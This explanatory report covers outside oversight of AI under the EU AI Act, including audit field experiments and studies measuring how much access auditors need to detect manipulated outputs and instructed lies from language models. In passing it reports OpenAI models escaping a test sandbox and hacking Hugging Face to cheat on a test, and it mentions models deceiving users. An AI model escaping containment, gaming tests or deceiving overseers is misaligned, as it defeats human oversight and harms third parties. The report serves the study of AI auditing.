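# Outside researchers, journalists and civil society in AI oversight: finding risks and checking compliance when experts are scarce

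## Who the outsiders are and why regulators need them

In outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people who work for neither the AI companies nor the regulators look for risks in AI systems and check whether companies follow rules and keep promises. Academics, non-profit evaluators, journalists, advocacy groups and volunteers take part. Regulators need them because the companies hold most of the expertise and nearly all of the information, while government offices have few technical staff.

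The European Union illustrates the problem. Its 2024 AI Act sets binding duties for the companies that make the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had legal powers to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The two units that do most of this work have about 70 people in total.

### Why the risks are hard to list in advance

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, quote the legal definition, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Act, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its "provider".

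Older AI systems mostly did one thing. Gstrein and colleagues mention a model that found brain tumours in scans from one medical centre but did much worse on scans from another. That was a serious failure, but a tester would have known to give the model scans from several hospitals and count the tumours it missed. It is harder to know how to test a general-purpose model, because nobody has fixed what it is for. Gstrein and colleagues point out that a model without a specific purpose also does not fit easily into any of the AI Act's four risk levels, which sort uses of AI from banned to minimal risk.

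People have already found a wide range of uses for language models. Lawyers in the United States and South Africa have filed court papers citing fake cases generated by a language model. Criminals can use the models to write phishing messages or malicious code, and attackers can get around a model's safeguards by wording their input cleverly.

A company that builds a downstream product, such as a tutoring service or a customer helpline, on another company's model adds its own instructions, data and software, and the combination may fail in ways that the model alone does not. A fault in the model itself can appear in every product built on it. Providers also update their models often, and a test result holds only for the version tested.

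AI models can fail in odd ways. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU's list of large-scale risks already included "loss of control", but such a broad category is little help to a tester deciding where to look.

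### Finding risks and checking conformity

Outsiders do two jobs that people often treat as one. Risk identification means finding a way a system can cause harm, whether or not any rule forbids it. Conformity checking means finding out whether a provider or system meets a stated rule, standard or promise.

Feng and colleagues' 2023 study of 14 language models is an example of outsiders finding a risk. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the results suggest that many popular systems lean politically when they answer sensitive questions, which could spread some ideologies at the expense of others. The researchers suspected a possible harm and tested for it, which they could do without any rule against a political lean.

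A British campaign is an example of the second job. In August 2025 PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking international pledges on safe development, because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without details of its safety testing, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. The campaigners didn't have to run the model to make this complaint; they needed the text of the pledge, the release date and whatever Google had published by then. The accusation doesn't establish a breach, which depends on exactly what the company promised and by when.

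Risk identification is open-ended and benefits from many people with different knowledge trying different things. Conformity checking needs a fixed text and evidence that the company cannot quietly alter. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, so it is mainly a form of conformity checking, though a good auditor will often discover new risks along the way.

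Both jobs depend on access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as anyone with a ChatGPT account can. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal computations. Some questions require records instead, because even the complete weights don't show how the provider ran its own safety tests or which bad results it left out.

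### Internal, hired and independent checks

Most testing of a new model happens inside the company that made it. Its staff have the best access to the system and know it best, but their employer decides what they test, how long they have and what the public gets to read.

A company may also hire an outside firm, which can bring skills the company lacks and may get deep access under contract. But the company chooses the firm, sets the scope and pays, and it may have a say over publication. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or safety practices and reports its own conclusions. It often has the least access of all. The same organisation can do both contract and independent work, so readers of its results should check who chose the questions, who paid and who could have stopped publication for each piece of work.

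Academics have time for questions that take long to answer, and they usually publish their methods. Non-profit evaluators and investigators do more of the routine testing. Digital-rights and consumer groups mostly work on the rules. The joint letter in the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* lists Access Now, European Digital Rights, AlgorithmWatch, the investigative non-profit AI Forensics and the European consumer organisation BEUC among its signatories. They were defending Article 49(2) of the AI Act, which requires a company to register a system used in a sensitive area even if the company decides it is not "high-risk". Without the register entry, an outsider would have trouble learning that the company had made that decision.

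Journalists also check compliance, sometimes ahead of the regulator. In August 2026 the Commission wrote to AI developers that had not published the training data summary the Act requires. Euractiv had already reported that many developers gave only sketchy information or none, according to its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nobody has shown that this reporting prompted the letters.

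Volunteers are the least organized group. Some test chatbots at home, trying to make them fail, and post what they find. Others lobby politicians. PauseAI's UK members, for example, emailed their own MPs before the Google letter received its 60 signatures.

### What providers must do, and how much rests on their word

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out a few basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document certain information about the model and supply it to the authorities or to the companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

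Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to protect those models against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers. The Commission's examples of these risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

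In nearly every case the provider writes the evidence. It describes its own model, runs or commissions its own risk assessment and makes the first decision on whether an event was serious enough to report. The training summary is the only document that the Act's basic duties require every provider to publish. Outsiders can see when a summary is missing or thin, but they can seldom tell whether it is true. In November 2026 three advocacy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made the same complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify them, for instance on computing power and test results. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but the structure of the law supports their point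 about self-declarations.

The voluntary 2025 Code of Practice shows providers how to meet these duties. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

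The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Christoph describes escalating powers, starting with Article 91, under which the office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel (a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office) raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model directly under Article 92 and request access, including to source code. Under Article 93 it can order changes and, at the extreme, take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 the same limit applies to a provider that withholds information the office has demanded or refuses it access to a model.

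Before August, access depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to open its Claude Mythos model to EU institutions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who followed the process on the providers' side, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, these companies all had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, but only some developers of the most advanced models received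 safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring after release, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and what developers do with safety advice from outside. The Commission is therefore already treating a company's dealings with outsiders as something to supervise.

By November the Commission had more questions, Uuk reports. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission had to rely on the companies for the number of incidents because it had no independent count.

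The EU AI Act also generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the Hugging Face break-in fell into what *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) calls a murky area for enforcement. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Most outsiders could not have caught the problem either, because they can test only what a company puts on sale.

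### The shortage of staff

Published counts of the AI Office's staff differ, mostly because they cover different units. On 28 July 2026, Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for those two teams.

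The safety unit does not seem to be growing. Earlier in 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late September, the *New York Times* still counted about 40, according to Uuk.

More posts are planned, but reports conflict on when they will be filled. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people as if they were joining immediately. Soares describes the same 38 posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expects about 40 positions to open during 2027. The two more detailed accounts agree on 2027, so the office is probably handling its first year of enforcement with roughly the staff it had at the start.

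Outside estimates of the staff needed are far higher. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, Christoph notes. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. Both figures are untested judgements about workload. Meanwhile, the workload has grown because an amending law of July 2026 gave the office sole oversight of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

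Pay is one reason the EU AI Office struggles to fill posts. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant the following autumn. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The office did attract early recruits from Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two of its staff moved in the opposite direction in 2025.

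The British institute had a larger technical team than the AI Office in Brussels, with about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much civil-service procedure. But when Transformer compared the two, Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce.

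National authorities in the EU's member states enforce the Act for most other AI systems. The European Commission has said effective enforcement will depend on governments designating these authorities and giving them enough resources.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Forty specialists can oversee half a dozen companies more closely than they can the whole industry. The office can also bring in members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate models, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These measures rely on people outside the office, who are also scarce. Christoph thinks there are even fewer independent evaluators able to assess the most advanced models than there are staff in the office.

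## Theory and field experiments on outside monitors

The AI Office has about 40 safety specialists, so it has to decide how much to search for breaches itself and how much to wait for others to report them. Political scientists described this choice long before general-purpose AI existed, and economists have since run large experiments on it in pollution control and road building. The researchers could check the monitors' reports by sampling smoke or digging holes in a road.

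### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argue that US legislators rationally prefer "fire alarms" to "police patrols" when overseeing government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With fire alarms, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. They use this preference to explain why critics saw few patrols and concluded that Congress was neglecting its duty.

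A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that breaks no rule, and it misses every violation outside the sample it checks. With an alarm, the people who complain have already done the searching. McCubbins and Schwartz added that alarms suit vaguely worded laws, because it is hard to tell whether anyone has violated a vague goal until an aggrieved person brings a concrete case. This argument applies fairly well to regulators overseeing companies. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" is similarly vague, and a documented complaint can give the AI Office a specific case to rule on.

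But an alarm works only if somebody outside notices the harm and can trace it to its source. A user who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may well complain, but a job applicant whom a model has ranked too low probably won't. Outsiders can't see that a company protects its model weights badly until somebody steals them. A regulator that mostly answers complaints will therefore focus on visible harms, even if the hidden ones are larger.

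Complainants also have their own aims, so a rival company or campaign group may exaggerate, or accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. The inquiry then wastes everyone's time. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a related disagreement among scholars. Some assumed that expert officials would systematically use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating power to them amounted to giving it up. Others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this. Either assumption would be rash with AI, because a complaint helps only if the regulator can tell whether it is true.

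### An illustrative example

Suppose a regulator can run 20 inquiries a year, 5 percent of the firms it oversees are in breach, and an inquiry always finds a breach if there is one. If the regulator picks firms at random, it would find an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 breach a year. In roughly one year out of three, it would find none.

Now suppose outsiders send in more reports than the regulator can follow up, and 30 percent of the reports are right. If the regulator spends all 20 inquiries on reports, it finds six breaches. But it first has to read the reports and discard duplicates and obvious mistakes. If that takes half its capacity, it can make only ten inquiries and finds three breaches.

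| How the regulator picks its inquiries | Inquiries | Share that find a breach | Breaches found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| From outside reports, with no sorting cost | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| From outside reports, when sorting takes half the capacity | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Outside reports can therefore be useful even if most of them are wrong. If sorting them takes half of the regulator's capacity, they still beat random checks as long as more than 10 percent are right. If 30 percent are right, sorting could take up to five-sixths of that capacity before random checks did as well.

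The result looks worse if outsiders can't detect some breaches, say four out of five. Their reports would still lead the regulator to three or six breaches a year, but only visible ones, and it could go a decade without finding any of the hidden ones. If all 20 inquiries were random checks, they would find an average of 0.8 hidden breaches a year. Making just five of them random would find one about every five years, which is poor but better than never finding any. Random checks also let the regulator estimate how common breaches are, whereas the firms that outsiders complain about are not a representative sample.

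For AI, the "firms" in this example are better read as individual claims that companies make. The AI Office deals with so few companies that it could look into all of them, but not into everything each one does. A provider makes many separate claims about its tests, safeguards and training data, and makes them again for each new model, so the office has to choose which claims to investigate.

### Capture and the third party

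A small office that deals with the same few companies year after year may also grow too close to them. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that the conditions that help a regulator and a company learn to cooperate, such as repeated dealings and room for discretion, also favour corruption and "capture", in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, give one agency several industries and rotate staff, but all of these also make cooperation harder. Rotation would be especially harmful in AI, where the office already struggles to hire specialists.

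To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups power inside the regulatory process. A group would see the information that the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company and be able to go to court if the regulator failed to act. A company that had won over the officials would still have to deal with the group. Ayres and Braithwaite analysed the idea using both game theory and a political theory of empowerment. To their surprise, both analyses showed that some forms of capture are desirable, so they want the groups to counter only the harmful forms.

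One objection is that the third party has interests too. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take seriously enough the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their scheme is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The objection also applies to AI. PauseAI and other campaigners for tougher control of AI may be right, but they don't speak for the whole public, and a group that depends on industry money could lean the opposite way.

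Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, describe a wider range of outsiders. They define an "intermediary" as anyone who stands between a regulator and the "target" of its rules and helps to change the target's behaviour. This includes auditors, certifiers and non-profits that watch an industry without being asked. Regulators use them because they bring expertise, people on the ground, independence or public trust that the regulator lacks.

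Adding an intermediary creates new ways for oversight to fail. A company can capture the intermediary, most easily when it pays the fee and can shop around. In 2012 a factory in Karachi burned down shortly after accredited private auditors had certified it. An intermediary can also capture the regulator. Inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it costs them less, so they press for rules that an inspector can check on paper. AI evaluators could easily end up lobbying for mandatory tests of the kind they already sell. A regulator can also dominate an intermediary, or bring one in mainly to appear active.

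In their later *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott and colleagues stress that it matters who selects intermediaries and how. This claim has some of the best experimental support in this literature.

### Who pays the auditor: Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors both said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

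Something like this is to be expected when the audited party chooses the auditor. A plant can drop an auditor who reports bad news, so a reputation for leniency brings in work. If both sides have agreed on the result beforehand, neither has a reason to pay for measurements. The threat of losing a licence gives auditors a reason to report accurately, but only if somebody checks their work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the state regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly selected half of the plants worked under new rules:

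- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

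The other plants continued as before, and near the end the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of them. For particulate matter in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where they would show compliance without seeming suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the hired auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

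Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying it. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the improvement, because it can't be explained by better auditors moving to the reformed half.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the effect, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the dirtiest plants improved most because the regulator ordered closures or cut off power mainly when a plant was far over the limit, so only the worst polluters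 had much to fear from an honest report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an unmonitored auditor could have kept the money. They also warn that the engineers doing the repeat visits might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

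The same conflict of interest arises when an AI company hires a firm to test its models, but the remedy is harder to copy because there is no agreed numerical limit on how manipulative a chatbot may be, as there is for what a smokestack may emit. An auditor could bias a report on manipulation by choosing certain test questions, and if a second team used different questions and got a different result, that would not prove anyone dishonest. Repeat checks should work better for narrow tests with fixed scoring. For those tests, AI has an advantage over smokestacks, because a company can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas the Gujarat engineers had to measure different smoke on a different day. The second team would still need to know that it had received the right copy.

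Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. Learning a developer's internal systems probably takes at least as long.

Auditors may have a stronger reason to protect their reputations for accuracy when there are few of them in a market. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but note that, in recent US history, even very concentrated audit markets did not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. They cite research comparing two credit agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency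 plausibly had more business at stake. For AI, a few well-known evaluators are a weak substitute for a payer with no stake in a favorable result. Proposals for such a payer exist, but nobody has tested one in AI in a randomized experiment.

### Auditors and villagers: Indonesia

The Gujarat auditors were professionals, whereas Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared professional auditors with ordinary citizens. He studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to build a gravel road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Local officials could steal by inflating receipts or by billing for work that villagers had done for free.

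Before building began, Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly visit, compared with the normal chance of about 4 percent. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public shame and, in theory, prosecution.

Olken separately encouraged villagers to do the monitoring. In about a third of the villages, his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Anyone could attend, but Javanese villagers think it rude to come without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and the comments were summarized at each meeting.

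To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also had four short test roads built without theft, to measure how much material is normally lost to wind and spillage. The gap between the estimated cost of a road and the village's accounts averaged 24 percent of spending.

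The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40 percent, and comment forms brought in hundreds of comments per village, but neither measure significantly reduced missing spending overall. Invitations reduced missing labour payments but had no effect on missing materials, which were three-quarters of the cost. Olken's explanation is that workers who have lost pay have a personal reason to speak up, while everyone can leave complaints about missing materials to somebody else. Comment forms helped in some cases, but only when schools handed them out and village leaders couldn't steer them to their supporters.

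*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later reanalysis of Olken's experiment, found that inviting villagers to take part did reduce missing spending by a large amount where no government audit was coming, but had no effect where one was. People in audited villages attended meetings less, spoke less, and were less likely to raise corruption or act on it, apparently because they left the job to the auditors. Olken had assigned audits and invitations independently, which makes the comparison fairly sound, although each group has only about 100 villages. If the finding holds, a regulator that announces thorough official checks may lose some of its volunteers.

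The audits also had limits. Almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in audited villages, and officials there gave more project jobs to relatives, perhaps as a replacement for stealing. The auditors mostly reported faulty procedure and seldom had evidence that would prove a crime. An audit of an AI company's safety paperwork could easily turn up mostly procedural faults too, because a missing signature is easier to find than a badly designed test.

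The Indonesian road programme paid for projects in some 15,000 villages a year, so auditing all of them would be a large undertaking. Few companies make the most capable AI models, so a regulator with enough staff could promise each of them a full audit every year. But the regulator would have trouble telling whether its audits reduced harm or only improved the paperwork, because there is no independent measure of how much harm a company's safety work prevents. In Indonesia, Olken had an independent measure of what officials had built, so he knew how much was missing.

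Olken's split between wages and materials suggests that complaints from the public will miss some problems. People will report a chatbot that has hurt them or copied their work, but far fewer will spend their free time checking how well a company tested whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, even though everyone would benefit.

### Complaints about polluters: China

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when outsiders complain about a breach that is already on record. China's environment ministry requires its largest industrial polluters to have automatic meters, and it publishes the hourly readings next to each plant's legal limit, so anyone can see which plants are breaking the rules. In 2019, more than a third of the plants exceeded their limits at least once.

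The experiment ran from May to December 2020 and covered all 24,620 metered plants, which the researchers assigned to groups at random. When a plant in the comparison group broke a limit, the researchers did nothing. For most of the other plants, a volunteer complained privately, by messaging or calling the local regulator or by calling the plant. For one plant in seven, the volunteer posted nearly the same words on Weibo, a Chinese social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator.

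Private complaints cut violations by about 24 percent and public complaints by about 62 percent, compared with the plants left alone. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions by 12.2 percent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 percent. The improvement came from plants that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment.

The researchers then paid a marketing firm to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts, which otherwise got fewer than one. Regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. A popular post was a warning sign of unrest, and local officials had told the team that preventing unrest was a main aim of their work and that directors of environmental bureaus had lost their jobs over it.

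Buntaine and colleagues also checked whether attention to some plants led regulators to neglect others. They put 95 percent of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70 percent in others. Plants that drew no complaints polluted no more in the 95 percent cities than in the 70 percent cities. This is encouraging for a small regulator, but the experiment added few complaints. According to the 2022 working paper, volunteers filed 2,941 complaints across 333 regional governments, or about nine per government over eight months. Other citizens filed about 272,000 pollution complaints in the same period, so the volunteers added only about 1 percent. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if outsiders sent a small office far more reports than it could handle.

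The volunteers applied pressure using facts from the government's own meters. The experiment is therefore good evidence about checking compliance, but it provides no evidence about finding unknown risks. The closest match in AI is a duty that anyone can check from outside, such as publishing a training data summary. If a company has published nothing, a public complaint rests on a firm fact, as the Weibo posts did. A complaint that a model is dangerous has no such fact to support it, so the company can dispute it.

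Plants could also comply quickly and at little cost, because most large ones already owned the cleaning equipment and had switched it off to save energy. A visit from an inspector could therefore get results within days. An AI company can publish a missing document nearly as fast, but no one has a ready fix for a model that deceives its users. Officials in Brussels also may not respond to a popular post as Chinese officials did. They don't face the same threat to their careers, and with so few AI companies to watch, they may already have read about the problem in the newspapers.

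The working paper also gives a rare figure for how much work it takes to separate real violations from false alarms. The meters flagged 12,596 apparent violations, but many came from idle plants or faulty readings, and only 5,366 were real. Twelve graduate students in environmental science worked four to five hours a day for the whole experiment to check them, or about an hour per flag. The students had a meter reading and a legal limit for every case, whereas a report that a chatbot manipulates its users comes with no such measurement or limit, and checking it could take a specialist days.

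## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Olken could tell how well monitoring worked because engineers had dug holes in the roads. AI researchers can do something similar by building a fault into a model, giving the model to an auditor and seeing whether the auditor finds the fault. They can then repeat the audit and give the auditor more access.

Outside evaluators have long wanted to look inside models, and companies have resisted in order to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that this dispute leaves out two other things an auditor needs, data and computing power ("compute"). They measured how access, data and compute together affected three audits with known answers.

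### How the experiments work

The researchers first choose what the auditor has to find out, such as the size of a bias, and a score for how well the auditor does. The "auditor" is a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor may see and gives an answer. The researchers train it on cases with known answers and score it on new ones. Then they vary three resources:

- **Access.** A neural network passes its input through a series of hidden layers, each of which computes numbers ("activations") for the next. At the lowest level of access, the probe gets only the model's final output. The next level adds the raw score behind that output or, for a language model, the probabilities of the words in its reply. Each further level opens one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input.
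- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can make.
- **Compute.** This is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

Goyal and colleagues train probes at every combination of access ℓ, data n and compute p, with 64 runs for each. They write each combination as r = (ℓ, n, p) and the best score they can get with it as P(r).

A level curve joins all the combinations with the same score, as a contour line on a hiking map joins points at the same height. If one curve includes both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can make up for less access with more queries. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible. If the curve runs parallel to one axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit. An auditor who can't access hidden layers could use such a curve to work out how many extra queries to ask for instead, or learn that no number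 would be enough.

P(r) is a lower bound, because a better method might score higher with the same resources. A high score therefore shows that the resources were enough, but a low score doesn't prove that they were too few. The curves also slightly overstate performance, since they show the best of the 64 runs on the test data.

### Fairness gaps and manipulated answers

For the fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that take in five numbers and answer yes or no. One of the five numbers says which of two groups a case belongs to. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

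gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a classifier gives a positive result for 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The probe had to estimate this gap using between 4 and 100 queries.

A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the outputs already contain everything needed to measure the gap.

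The result for compute is less convincing than the one for data. A person could estimate this gap by subtracting one average from another, which takes almost no compute. The probe instead had to learn to estimate it from a list of inputs and distances, 5,450 numbers for 100 queries, and the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide. Some of the benefit of compute probably comes from this design.

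The second audit tested whether the probe could detect a company cheating by answering an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Using 1,500 small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues replaced honest responses with the response to a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

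With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps traces of the real input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes seldom helped. Full access brought the average to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which performed close to chance.

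The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a variant of the test, Goyal and colleagues swapped in the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. Those inputs were borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so an auditor could catch nearly all of the swaps from the raw score alone. A more determined company might also send false activations. The researchers expect this to be harder than faking an answer, but they didn't test it.

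In both audits, the researchers trained the probes on more than 1,000 other classifiers whose true gaps or manipulations they knew. The list of three resources leaves out this training set, and nobody has a similar set of ChatGPT versions with known faults.

### Lies told by language models

The third audit used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The numbers are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. In the transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In one example, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

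The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain came from the first hidden layer available to the probe, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

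The table also shows when more transcripts can make up for less access. With word probabilities, 1,000 transcripts did slightly better than 3,000 without them, so adding the probabilities helped about as much as tripling the data. More transcripts could not make up for lacking the hidden layer, except with Mistral; 3,000 transcripts without the layer still did worse than 100 with it. When a small probe had only the text of 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma might be too weak for Mistral.

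The text-only auditor was handicapped, though, because its probe got only a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order, and had no general knowledge to check the reply against. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city would catch Llama's lie from the text alone. Access to the hidden layer should matter more for statements the auditor can't check, which are also where a lie detector would be most useful.

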